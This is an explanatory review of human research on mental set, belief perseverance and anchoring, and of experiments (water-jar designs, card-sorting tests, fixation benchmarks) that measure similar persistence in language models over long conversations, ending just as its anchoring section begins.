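# Mental set and belief perseverance in language models over long conversations

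## Mental set, belief perseverance and how a language model could show them

Mental set is the tendency to keep using a method that worked before when a better one is available or the old one no longer works. Psychologists also call it by its German name, *Einstellung*. Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a conclusion after someone has withdrawn or discredited the only evidence for it. Experiments on mental set in people go back to the 1920s, and the best-known ones on belief perseverance to the 1970s.

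Language models can end up in similar situations. Over a long conversation, a model may solve several problems by one method, assume something the user never said, or settle on an answer, and then receive a message that should make it change its method, assumption or answer. It makes sense to start with the human experiments, partly because researchers have borrowed their designs to test models and partly because they show how much care it takes to tell stubbornness from good sense.

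### The water jars

Abraham Luchins published the classic demonstration of mental set in 1942. A solver has three unmarked jars of known capacity and unlimited water, and must say how to measure out a given amount. DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* reproduces nine of the problems. In one, jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then pours from it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. The same formula, B − A − 2C, solves several problems in a row.

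In a later problem, the jars hold 23, 49 and 3 and the target is 20. The formula still works (49 − 23 − 6 = 20), but so does filling A and pouring off C once (23 − 3 = 20). Psychologists call this a critical problem, because it shows which method the solver uses when both work. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the formula gives 42 and only A − C works. This is an extinction problem, which is meant to break the habit.

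Most people with practice in the long method miss the short one. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, reports that in one of Luchins's groups of college freshmen, 77% of the solutions to the first two critical problems used the long formula. A later replication by Crooks and McNeil (2009), *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, varied the amount of practice. They gave 81 undergraduates between 0 and 40 practice problems, then two critical problems, one extinction problem and two more critical problems.

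| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both first critical problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both later critical problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Luchins had reported, without systematic data, that practice problems beyond the first made no difference. Crooks and McNeil conclude that he was wrong. The first critical problems alone are not clear evidence for this, since most of the drop comes with a single practice problem and the trained groups averaged only about a dozen people each. The extinction problem is better evidence. Everyone who had done five or ten practice problems still found the short method once the long one had failed, but more than half of those who had done forty did not.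 Boredom or fatigue could explain some of this, because the students with forty problems spent up to half an hour longer at the task. Their speed counts against that explanation, since they were the fastest group and took about 18 seconds on their last practice problem, compared with 32 for students who had only one.

The bottom row is also relevant to any comparison with machines. It shows that after one clear failure of the old method, the students with long practice still did not perform like the untrained students. Many of them found A − C when they had to, then went back to B − A − 2C as soon as it worked again.

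### Beliefs that outlast their evidence

A person can use an inefficient method without believing anything false. To study beliefs, psychologists needed a case where it is clear how far a person ought to change their mind, and everyday disagreements rarely provide one. If a friend hears a decent argument against capital punishment and shifts only slightly, nobody can say whether the shift was too small. In the debriefing design, the experimenter gives people evidence, lets them form a belief, and then reveals that the evidence was invented. People should then return to whatever they believed before they saw the evidence.

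Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, tested whether people keep beliefs about their own abilities after learning that the evidence for them was false. In two experiments with 60 high school students and 144 undergraduates, participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity, and were told they had done well or badly. The experimenters then revealed that they had assigned this feedback at random beforehand. Participants understood and accepted this, but those who had been told they did well still rated their ability higher and predicted better future results than those who had been told they did badly. Observers who watched the whole procedure, including the debriefing, also kept their impressions. A longer debriefing that explained the perseverance effect generally removed participants'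 mistaken beliefs about themselves.

Self-esteem does not explain that result well, because it fits badly with the observers and with the people who went on thinking they were bad at the task. A later study, *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980), used a subject that nobody had much reason to care about. Stanford undergraduates read case histories of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, along with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. For half of the students the successful firefighter was the bold one, and for the other half he was the cautious one. In the first experiment, every student in these groups then wrote an explanation of the link between risk-taking and success. Two thirds of them then learned that the experimenters had made up the crucial information, that other students had received the opposite pattern, and that nobody running the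 study knew the true relationship.

On one measure, students predicted how many risky choices good and bad firefighters would make on five new test items. The score is the percentage for good firefighters minus the percentage for bad ones, so a positive number means that a student associates risk-taking with success. The two groups averaged +41.8 and −10.9 without the debriefing, and +31.7 and −5.5 with it. Students who had never seen the case histories averaged +19.4, so the debriefed groups still differed from this baseline in opposite directions. The study describes the beliefs as surviving "virtually intact", which is a little strong for this measure, since the gap between the groups shrank from about 53 points to 37. A fully effective debriefing would have eliminated the gap.

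The second experiment tested whether perseverance depended on writing an explanation. Sixty students were split evenly among six conditions, and only some wrote an explanation before the debriefing. On the same measure, the gap between the two groups was about 81 points with no debriefing. It was 68 points for debriefed students who had first written an explanation and 36 for debriefed students who had not. Writing an explanation was therefore unnecessary for perseverance but made it considerably stronger. Anderson and colleagues suggest that once someone has a causal explanation, it remains convincing without the data that prompted it. A student who has imagined a brave firefighter saving people from a burning building can still find that scenario plausible after learning that the case histories were fiction. In interviews afterwards, the students described the debriefing accurately and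 voiced no suspicion of it. They still thought the relationship they had seen was the real one, and one warned the experimenters that they would never persuade anybody of the opposite.

Causes also matter in related research on corrected news reports. Participants read a series of messages about an event, such as a fire, in which an early message suggests a cause and a later one withdraws it. Another group reads the same story without the false cause, and both groups answer indirect questions about what happened. People who read the corrected version still draw more inferences from the false cause than people who never saw it. Psychologists now call this the continued influence effect, and Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published influential experiments on it in 1994.

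Readers who got the correction immediately made as many inferences from the misinformation as readers who got it later. This counts against the explanation that people keep relying on misinformation because they fail to revise everything they inferred before the correction. Giving readers another cause for the event did help. In a related conference paper, Johnson and Seifert found that people went on using discredited information when it explained the event, but not when the same content appeared only in passing. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) describes the effect as occurring even in people who remember the correction well, so forgetting does not explain it. The paper also reports that a detailed warning beforehand weakened the effect without removing it.

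In this research and in the debriefing studies, the key event is a retraction, a message that withdraws a piece of evidence without asserting its opposite. "The report about the paint was a mistake" is a retraction, while "the fire was arson" is new evidence for a different cause. Researchers can easily overlook this difference when they adapt an experiment on people for language models.

Anchoring is the tendency of estimates to shift toward a value stated earlier, even when that value carries no information about the answer. People who have just seen an arbitrary high number tend to guess higher on an unrelated question than people who have just seen a low one.

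### How a model writes, and why that could produce persistence

A language model produces text one word at a time (strictly, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one). At each step it computes a probability for every possible next word, given all the text so far, and a program picks one of the likely candidates. That word joins the text and the step repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

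P(reply | context) = P(word 1 | context) × P(word 2 | context, word 1) × P(word 3 | context, words 1 and 2) × …

The context is all the text that the model takes as input when it produces its next word. In a conversation, this normally includes every earlier turn (a message from the user or a reply from the model). The model's own earlier replies therefore shift the probabilities of what comes next, just as the rest of the text does.

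Training sets the parameters, the many numbers inside the model that turn a context into probabilities. A conversation ordinarily doesn't change them, whereas the brain of the student with the jars has changed a little by the fortieth problem. So if a model behaves differently on the fortieth problem than on the first, the cause has to be the text that has accumulated in between.

That text can have a strong effect because models learn from examples in it. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (Haq, Chhaya and colleagues, 2025) describes this ability, called in-context learning, as adapting to a new task through examples in the prompt, without further training. For example, if a user shows a model three dates converted to an unusual format, it will usually convert a fourth the same way. Now suppose a model has just solved five jar problems with B − A − 2C. Its context holds five worked examples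 of that method and a sixth problem that looks just like them. In-context learning, which helped with the dates, would make the model likely to use the long formula again.

ACT-R, a general theory of human cognition, sounds rather similar. As Sergeyuk, Titov and colleagues (2023) summarise it in *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving*, people choose a method partly by its record of success and partly by how close it seems to bring them to the goal. Examples in a language model's context could act as that record of success. The likeness is loose, though, because a model might keep using a method that recurs in its context whether or not the method ever succeeded.

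Something like belief perseverance could arise in a related way. When a user retracts a piece of evidence, the retraction adds a sentence to the context, but the original evidence stays there, along with the conclusion the model drew from it and often a paragraph explaining that conclusion. The firefighter study suggests that the explanation is important. Students who explained the link had to remember their explanation, whereas a model's explanation stays in the context word for word.

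None of this requires a motive, though people often have motives for holding on to a belief. *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (Efstratiou and De Cristofaro, 2022) reviews evidence that people judge the rigour of a scientific study by whether they like its conclusion, and that they defend beliefs that mark them as members of a group. A model's earlier text can raise the odds of similar text even if the model has no group to stay loyal to and no embarrassment to avoid. The firefighter students persevered in their beliefs with little or nothing at stake, so a lack of motive does not imply that models are better at changing course.

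The mechanism allows persistence but does not determine how much occurs. A retraction is also part of the context, and a well-trained model could give it full weight. An unfounded complaint from the user is part of the context too, and may lead a model away from a correct answer. Experiments are needed to measure how strong each of these influences is in practice.

### Three distinctions

A model might keep using an old method without holding on to a discredited conclusion, or the reverse. A student who uses B − A − 2C on a critical problem gets the right amount of water and believes nothing false about it. The students in the firefighter study had no procedure to repeat, but they kept believing a claim about the world. To test whether a model keeps a method, an experimenter needs a problem that has a shorter solution or one where the old method fails. Testing whether it keeps a conclusion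 requires a retraction and a comparison group that never saw the evidence.

The source of the habit matters too. Luchins created the jar habit in the laboratory within minutes, but people also bring habits with them. Sergeyuk and colleagues looked for such habits among Python programmers by screening for those who wrote a less efficient form of code although they said they knew the recommended one. Of 129 programmers, 57 qualified, and 39 of these completed the experiment. Changing the colours of the code editor, with or without an instruction to forget the earlier tasks and solutions, was not enough to make them switch. A model's habits can likewise come from its parameters or its context. If a model uses a clumsy method in its first reply of a new conversation, the habit comes from training. If it does so only after five clumsy replies, the habit comes from the conversation, and deleting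 those replies should remove it. The distinction also applies to the jar problems, since about a quarter of the untrained students in the replication failed to use the short method on both of the first critical problems, which practice could not have caused.

Persisting with the long formula may be sensible when it saves time, but that cannot explain all of the persistence. Shulman points out that someone who knows the formula by heart can finish a critical problem in a few seconds, and would probably need longer to stop and look for a shortcut. Crooks and McNeil had also told their trained students to work as fast as they could without losing accuracy, which strengthens his argument. However, Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012), in *Mind the Trap*, used a maze of letters with the same structure as the jar task, and their instructions strongly emphasised taking the shortest path. Two groups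 of 32 people still averaged 3.5 and 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, with a point for each test maze solved the long way and for each of the last two mazes that took over a minute. Saving time also cannot justify using the long formula on an extinction problem, where it gives the wrong amount.

Anderson and colleagues concede that holding on to a belief can be reasonable. A theory with support from several sources should survive the loss of one of them, and someone who is "buffeted about" by every stray challenge will often do worse than someone who stands firm. They add that even invented evidence can justify some lasting change of mind if it reminds a person of real evidence or of a causal mechanism they had overlooked. They still consider the firefighter beliefs excessive, because students were randomly assigned one of two stories that led to opposite conclusions, and the true relationship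 cannot be both more positive and more negative than students would otherwise have thought.

Language models often have good reason to keep a method or conclusion. A user who agreed on a file format in the second message still wants that format in the twentieth, and a model that has proved a result should keep it when the user merely sounds doubtful. Persistence becomes excessive when the information now available no longer supports the method or conclusion. It is equally an error to drop a method or conclusion that the information does support.

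### The fresh-start comparison

Applying that standard requires some estimate of what the model would do with the same information and no history. With people this takes a separate control group, since nobody can unsolve forty jar problems. With a model it is easy. The experimenter opens a new conversation, puts all the information into one message without the model's earlier replies, and asks for the answer. This is the fresh-start comparison, and its result is a difference between two probabilities:

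Δ = P(correct | merged information) − P(correct | full history)

Because a model's output varies from run to run, the experimenter estimates each probability by asking many times or using many tasks. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 runs when given the merged message and in 55 of 100 at the end of the conversation. Then Δ is 25 percentage points, and the history has lowered accuracy. A value near zero means the history made no difference on average. A negative value means it helped, as it might when an earlier reply contained something useful.

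The comparison works well for separating habits picked up in the conversation from habits learned in training. If a model fails equally often in both conditions, Δ is near zero, however stubborn the replies may look. The failures then come from the difficulty of the task or a bad approach learned in training, not from the conversation history.

The comparison provides much weaker evidence about which part of the history did the damage. The full conversation contains the model's earlier replies, but it is also longer, spreads the information over several messages and presents it in a particular order. A stricter version leaves the user's messages unchanged and removes or replaces only the model's replies. When the conversation includes a retraction, the merged message can contain both the false evidence and its withdrawal, which isolates the effect of the conversation around them. If it leaves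 both out, it resembles the control group in the firefighter study, and Δ also includes the influence of the evidence itself.

A positive Δ also does not prove rigidity. Accuracy can fall over a conversation because the model keeps repeating an early wrong answer or because it drops a right answer as soon as the user expresses doubt. Distinguishing the two requires checking whether the wrong answers match what the model said earlier or what the user suggested later.

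A test for mental set has to record which method the model used, because accuracy alone can miss the effect. In the jar replication, 79 of the 81 students solved both of the first critical problems correctly, but only 24 used the short method on both.

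## Fixation on a solution method

The answer to a water-jar problem is a list of pours, which shows the solver's method, whereas an arithmetic answer is the same number whether the calculation was long or clever. Haq and colleagues still used arithmetic when they looked for a mental set in language models in January 2025. Their experiment is a good place to start because they investigated nearly the same question about models that Luchins did about people.

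### Methods picked up during a conversation

Haq and colleagues gave three models six complex equations and six with a shortcut, in two orders. One of the shortcut equations is 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?. The long way to solve it is to add up the left side, which gives 21, and subtract 7 to get 14. The shortcut is to ignore the 7 on both sides and add 5 and 9. In a complex equation, such as 8 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, nothing cancels, so the solver has to go the long way (22 − 7 = 15). A model that forms a mental set should solve more of the shortcut equations the long way when the complex ones come first.

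The data do not establish that this happens. With six equations per condition, a single answer moves accuracy by almost 17 percentage points. If a model is right about half the time, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 29 points, so only a very large effect would stand out. Earlier examples mostly raised accuracy, so the accuracy figures don't support a mental set. They don't rule one out either, because the long method also gives the right answer to equations that have a shortcut. The number of steps a model writes should be more informative, but it varied with the format of the prompt rather than the order of the equations, and a set would have to come from the order.

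*Do Large Language Models Possess Human-like Cognitive Abilities* (Zhong, Song and Li, 2026) reviews 101 empirical papers that gave models tasks from the psychology laboratory. There still seems to be no language-model version of the water jar experiment that includes practice problems, critical problems and a control group that skips the practice, although some later tests cover parts of the design.

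*SenseMath* (2026) tests models on pairs of problems, one with an arithmetic shortcut and a control version that blocks it. When asked whether a shortcut applied, some models said yes whether or not it did. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, was right on 98% of the problems with a shortcut and on none of the controls. Most models were far better at judging whether a finished solution used a shortcut, with 91–100% correct. When models wrote such problems themselves, 33–62% of their attempts contained no working shortcut. These tests don't involve habits from earlier in a conversation, but they affect how to interpret a test like the one by Haq and colleagues, because a model that can't tell when a shortcut applies may take the long route even without having practiced it.

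A test adapted from research on infants is a closer match to fixation that develops during a conversation, because the prompt itself creates the habit. A baby who has found a toy several times in place A will often search there again after watching someone hide it in place B. In the version for language models, the prompt contains several multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always A, followed by one whose correct answer is B. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, includes an example in which Google's Gemini still answers A. But a model can develop a preference for a letter without having any method for solving the questions. The result is therefore evidence that repetition in the context can lead a model to a wrong answer, and only weak evidence about fixation on a method.

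### The card-sorting test

Much more research exists on a different test of flexibility, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists developed in the 1940s. In this test, the solver matches each new card to one of four cards, which show one red circle, two green stars, three yellow triangles and four blue crosses. A new card with two red triangles matches the first card by colour, the second by number and the third by shape. The experimenter says only "correct" or "incorrect". Once the solver has found the rule and applied it for a while, the rule changes without warning. A perseverative error is a response that follows a rule after feedback has shown it to be wrong, such as sorting by colour again after learning that colour is now incorrect.

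The card sorting test measures only half of what the water jar problems measure. In card sorting, the old rule stops working and the experimenter announces each failure, so the test most resembles the extinction problem. It has no equivalent of the critical problems, where the old method still works but a shorter one exists. A model could therefore do very well at card sorting and still miss every shortcut in the jar problems.

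When the rule changes from colour to shape, even a perfect solver sorts the next card by colour, because nothing has signalled the change, and usually gets it wrong. It must then guess between shape and number, and guesses wrong half the time. A perfect solver therefore makes about one error that follows the old rule after each change and, on average, half an error of another kind. Some researchers count the first, unavoidable error as perseverative and others do not.

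### Why two studies reached opposite results

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six open models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They described the cards in text and presented 102 of them in one long dialogue, which they repeated with 30 variations of the prompt. The first message said that the rule would change and gave an example of each possible rule. The models were right on 27% to 44% of cards, whereas healthy adults usually manage 70–80% and need about two cards to find a new rule.

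Between 31% and 50% of the models' answers were perseverative errors. These errors did not become rarer as a model saw more cards under the new rule, and accuracy fell over the dialogue for all six models. However, several of the models were not far from chance. A solver who chose colour, shape or number at random for every card would be right about a third of the time and would follow the previous rule about a third of the time. A model that never worked out a rule can hardly have kept following it after it changed, so "failure to learn from feedback" describes those models better than "perseveration". The smaller Qwen model is a more plausible case of real persistence, since 50% of its answers were perseverative errors and only 6% were errors of other kinds.

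Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, came to the opposite conclusion about three larger commercial models that can read images as well as text. Each session had 64 cards, and the rule changed after ten correct answers in a row. In one condition the models answered directly, and in the other they wrote out their reasoning first (a chain of thought). The table gives averages over ten sessions with text cards, where a category is one completed run of ten correct answers. The 30 human participants averaged 4.7 categories.

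| Model | Categories, direct | Categories, chain of thought | Perseverative errors, direct | Perseverative errors, chain of thought | Other errors, direct | Other errors, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 4.6 | 11.6 | 7.6 | 28.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.4 | 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.8 | 29.9 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 5.0 | 15.9 | 6.3 | 22.9 | 2.0 |

The direct-answer columns largely resolve the disagreement. When answering directly, these models made about 40 errors in 64 cards, so they were right on 37–39% of cards, within the range de Langis and colleagues found for much smaller models. The two experiments agree where their conditions are similar, and they differ because one also let the models reason in writing.

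Most of the improvement came from non-perseverative errors, which fell by roughly 20 to 27 per session, while perseverative errors fell by only 3 to 10. A solver who completes five categories has met at least four rule changes, and probably five, and must make an error to discover each one, so four or five of Claude's 6.3 perseverative errors were unavoidable. Written reasoning mainly helped the models find a rule and stick to it. It probably also helped them abandon old rules, but this experiment gives less evidence for that, because without reasoning the models seldom followed a rule long enough to need to abandon it.

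De Langis and colleagues deliberately excluded chain of thought and reasoning models (models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer). They wanted to measure internal probabilities at fixed points in the reply. They also argue that comparing reasoned answers with the human results would be unfair, because people in the original experiments answered in about a second and so gave quick, automatic responses. This is a fair point about comparing models with people, but it matters less for predicting what a model will do in a real conversation, where nobody prevents it from reasoning first. Models are used both with and without reasoning, and the results show that a finding from one condition does not carry over to the other.

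Other differences in design probably contributed. De Langis and colleagues changed the rule after 10 to 15 cards whether or not the model had learned it, so a slow learner could get a new rule before learning the old one. In the other experiment, the rule changed only after ten correct answers in a row, so a model that never managed this was never tested on a second rule. Counting completed categories is also a strict measure, since a mistake on the tenth card resets the run of correct answers to zero.

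The wording of the instructions also affected the results. Hao and colleagues normally told the models that the rule could not be a combination of features. When they removed that sentence, Gemini fell from 4.8 categories to 2.6, GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5 and Claude from 5.0 to 4.7, all with chain of thought. De Langis and colleagues found that scores varied so much across their 30 prompts that the ranking of two models sometimes reversed. Memory of the well-known test is a less likely explanation for the models' scores, because the results barely changed when Hao and colleagues rewrote it as a task about classifying alien planetary systems by orbit, atmosphere and number of moons.

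Presenting the cards as images caused separate problems. With images and chain of thought, GPT-4o completed only 2.5 categories and Gemini 2.9, while Claude completed 4.8. GPT-4o almost always counted six cards when there were five. A model that misreads a card will draw the wrong conclusion from the feedback and may then return to a rule it should have discarded.

### More perseverative errors, but quicker switching

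In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 120 people over 64 rounds, changing the rule after eight correct answers in a row. Four of the models beat the people, and the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, matched them. Yet those four models made more perseverative errors than other errors, whereas the people showed the reverse pattern.

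The models' pattern is roughly what very good play produces, which suggests that they were not more stubborn than people. Li and colleagues define a perseverative error as applying the old rule after a change, which includes the unavoidable first error. A perfect solver would therefore make about twice as many perseverative errors as other errors after each change. People made more non-perseverative errors because they made more random slips.

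Li and colleagues also fitted a mathematical model of learning to the choices, and it supports this reading. The model gives each solver three attention weights, for colour, shape and number, which add up to 1. After the feedback "incorrect", the weights change as follows:

new weights = (1 − p) × old weights + p × s

Here s divides attention among the features that the chosen card did not share with the new one. The parameter p, called punishment sensitivity, sets how strongly one failure counts. For example, suppose a solver with weights of 0.8 for colour and 0.1 each for shape and number sorts by colour and is wrong. Then s is 0 for colour and 0.5 for each of the others. If p is 0.9, the weight on colour drops to 0.08 and the solver will almost certainly try something else. If p is 0.2, it drops only to 0.64 and the solver will probably sort by colour again. A stubborn solver therefore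 has a low p. All five models had a higher p than the people did.

The comparison still favoured the models in one respect, because the prompt in every round listed each earlier card, the model's choice, the reason it had given and the result, whereas the people had to remember all of this. Everyone also received a strong hint, since the instructions said that the rule changes periodically and that error messages mean it is time to adjust.

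### The 2026 evaluation

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, dealt with the memory problem by testing eleven people twice, once with the history hidden and once with it in view. Seeing the history raised their average score from 0.78 to 0.84. The modest gain makes sense because the history shows the cards and results but not the rule.

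A solver completes a rule by giving five correct answers in a row, and the score for that rule is 5 divided by the number of guesses it took. A rule the solver never completes scores zero. The first guess after a rule change is usually wrong, so the best possible result is normally six guesses, for a score of 5/6, or 0.83. By chance, some cards fit both the old and the new rule, which can push an average slightly higher.

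Haznitrama and colleagues also report a perseverative rate with a stricter definition. They consider only turns where feedback has already eliminated at least one rule since the last change, and measure how often the model follows an eliminated rule. The unavoidable first error does not count, so a perfect solver scores zero. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), which tests a model called Centaur as a stand-in for human participants, uses a similar definition, a repeat of the incorrect category after negative feedback. A high rate under either definition is much better evidence of rigidity than a high rate in the studies that count every use of the old rule.

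The results below are for the easier version of the test, which has three possible rules. They are averages over three runs, with the models' usual reasoning switched on.

| Solver | Score, text | Perseverative rate, text | Score, images | Perseverative rate, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0% | 0.82 | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.80 | 0.3% | 0.86 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0% | 0.82 | 0% |
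| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.76 | 3% | 0.80 | 1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.84 | 0% | 0.11 | 32% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.84 | 0% | 0.34 | 20% |
| o4-mini | 0.79 | 1% | 0.35 | 9% |
| GLM 4.5V | 0.77 | 2% | 0.11 | 31% |
| GLM 4.6V | 0.30 | 12% | 0.19 | 44% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.23 | 73% | 0.42 | 62% |
| People, history hidden | 0.82 | – | 0.79 | – |
| People, history visible | 0.86 | – | 0.86 | – |

With text cards, eight of the ten models scored about as well as people and close to the practical maximum. They almost never went back to a rule after it had failed. There is now little doubt that models of this kind have the basic skill of dropping a failed rule after explicit feedback.

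Qwen3-VL-235B is an exception. Its reasoning version still followed an eliminated rule on 73% of the relevant turns, so the ability to reason in writing does not guarantee flexibility. A harder version of the task can also reveal a weakness that doesn't show in the easy version. GLM 4.5V's perseverative rate rose from 2% with text cards to 68% when the cards gained a background colour, which allowed a fourth rule.

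The two Grok models made many perseverative errors with images but none with text, although the logic of the task was identical. They probably misread the images and so lost track of which rule the feedback had eliminated, which can look like rigidity. Automatic notes that restated the model's recent guesses and the feedback on them tended to help on harder images, though the average gain fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

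Card-sorting scores may also be a poor guide to how models behave in ordinary conversations. Haznitrama and colleagues compared each model's score on harder text cards with its score on a separate test of switching between tasks, in which, for example, a model answers algebra questions after a run of examples about film reviews. The correlation was weak (r = 0.24, p = 0.50). Ten models are too few to rule out a real connection, but the result doesn't show that a model with a good card-sorting score will avoid getting stuck in a long chat.

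### Habits that come from training

In card sorting, the solver learns each rule during the test, but many fixations in practice come from earlier learning. A model trained on thousands of problems of one type may apply the standard solution to a new problem that only resembles them.

The medical benchmark mARC tests for this fixation with clinical cases in which the usual reasoning leads to the wrong answer. One case describes a patient who has no brain and takes anticoagulants, drugs that slow blood clotting. Medical texts closely link anticoagulants with bleeding in the brain, but this patient can't have such a bleed, so recommending precautions against one follows the usual association and ignores the facts of the case. A model can have the information that a brain bleed requires a brain and still fail to use it, just as the students with the jars could all subtract but overlooked the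 simpler solution.

Earlier models did poorly on mARC, but in January 2026 Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored 75%, compared with 66% for five physicians. Language models therefore do not inevitably fall for such questions. People fall for them too, since the physicians missed about a third of the cases. Their training presumably gave them much the same expectations as the models have.

Reasoning models can have the same problem with instructions. Research from 2025 found that they sometimes replaced an unusual instruction with a familiar problem template. For example, given a river-crossing puzzle in which the boat has room for everybody, a model might still plan to ferry the passengers across two at a time, which would solve the standard puzzle. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (2026) calls this reasoning rigidity and attributes it to expectations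 stored in the model's parameters, which override the user's explicit request. It distinguishes this from overthinking, in which a model keeps rechecking a simple answer. Stopping early would help an overthinking model, but a model solving the wrong puzzle has to change its approach.

This seems to conflict with the card-sorting results, where written reasoning helped so much. The difference may lie in the feedback. In card sorting, the model learns after every card whether it was right, so it has a clear failure to explain. A model that has misread a puzzle gets no such feedback. Each step of its reasoning then builds on the familiar version, and more steps do not help it notice the unusual condition. No experiment described here tests this explanation directly, but one could easily do so by telling the model partway through that its approach is wrong.

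*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tests for the same weakness with riddles and concludes that models respond to how a problem looks rather than to what it requires. The nine models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the problem is not confined to old or small systems. However, none ran in an extended-reasoning mode. They might not do as badly with reasoning switched on, since direct-answer and chain-of-thought results differed widely in card sorting.

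Interest in fixation goes back at least to *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023), which used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Contestants sort a wall of sixteen clues into four groups of four. Some clues seem to fit more than one group, so an obvious connection can lead a solver to put a clue in the wrong one. The study explicitly linked this to the Einstellung effect. The comparison holds up to a point, since in both cases a ready idea gets in the way of a better one. But in these puzzles the misleading associations come from general knowledge and the wall itself, not from a method the solver practised beforehand. The study is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about models.

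A habit from training can also interfere more as the text gets longer. In the Stroop task, people see the name of one colour printed in another, such as the word "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour, which is hard because reading the word is so practised that it interferes. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw* reports that the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on this task fell to almost zero as the sequences grew longer, while people remain accurate over long sequences. The models' reading habit comes from training, and the conversation may only weaken the effect of the instruction to name the ink. This matters for studies of long conversations because a model that returns to a trained habit at turn forty can look just like one that formed a new habit during the conversation.

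### What a valid test would need

To show that a conversation has created a mental set, an experimenter first needs problems on which the model finds the short method without any earlier conversation. Crooks and McNeil included a group of students with no practice for this reason, and the results of *SenseMath* suggest that experimenters shouldn't assume a model can find the short method.

A second, equally important control separates the effect of repeating a method from the effect of a longer context. Forty solved problems make the context both longer and more uniform, and models can get worse for either reason. One group of conversations should contain practice problems that all require the same long method, and another the same number of problems with a mixture of methods. If the model misses more shortcuts only after the uniform practice, the repeated method is the likely cause. If it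 does worse after both, the length of the conversation is enough to explain the result.

The answer should show which method the model used, as a list of pours does in the jar problem. Counting the steps in a written explanation is a poor substitute, because a model will write more steps whenever the prompt encourages it. The jar problem is so well known that a model may recognise the experiment and look for the trick, but rewording the problem can address this, much as Hao and colleagues replaced cards with planets.

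Copying is harder to distinguish from a mental set. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models acting as agents repeat a failed command mainly because its exact text is still in their context, and a model solving jar problems could repeat "B − A − 2C" for the same reason. The experimenter can separate the two by shuffling the labels, so that the largest jar is B in one problem and C in the next. The long method is then always "fill the largest, pour off the middle one once and the smallest twice", but the formula changes. A model that copies the old formula will get the wrong amount, whereas a model with a set will write a new formula for the old method.

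The instructions should also say that the fewest pours are best, much as Greenberg and colleagues asked for the shortest path in their mazes. Otherwise the model might reasonably infer from the earlier problems that the user prefers the long method. The test needs far more than six items. With 200 independent critical problems per condition, the standard error of a difference between conditions is at most 5 percentage points, small enough to detect a moderate effect.

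Finally, each model should do the test both with and without written reasoning, and the sequence should continue past the first critical problems. An extinction problem would show whether the model can find the short method when the long one fails. The critical problems after that are perhaps the most interesting, because by then the context contains many examples of the long method, a record of its failure and one success with the short method. A model that follows the majority of its examples should go back to the long method, as many of the heavily practised students did, while one that learns from the failure should keep using the short method.

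## Anchoring on numbers and answers already in the context

A mental set takes some practice to form, but a single number can be enough to shift an estimate. In the classic demonstration, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65. They then judged whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although the wheel obviously had nothing to do with the UN.

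The usual measure of this effect is the anchoring index:

index = (median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means that the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means that the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.4 to 0.6 as the typical value for people.

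### How strongly models anchor

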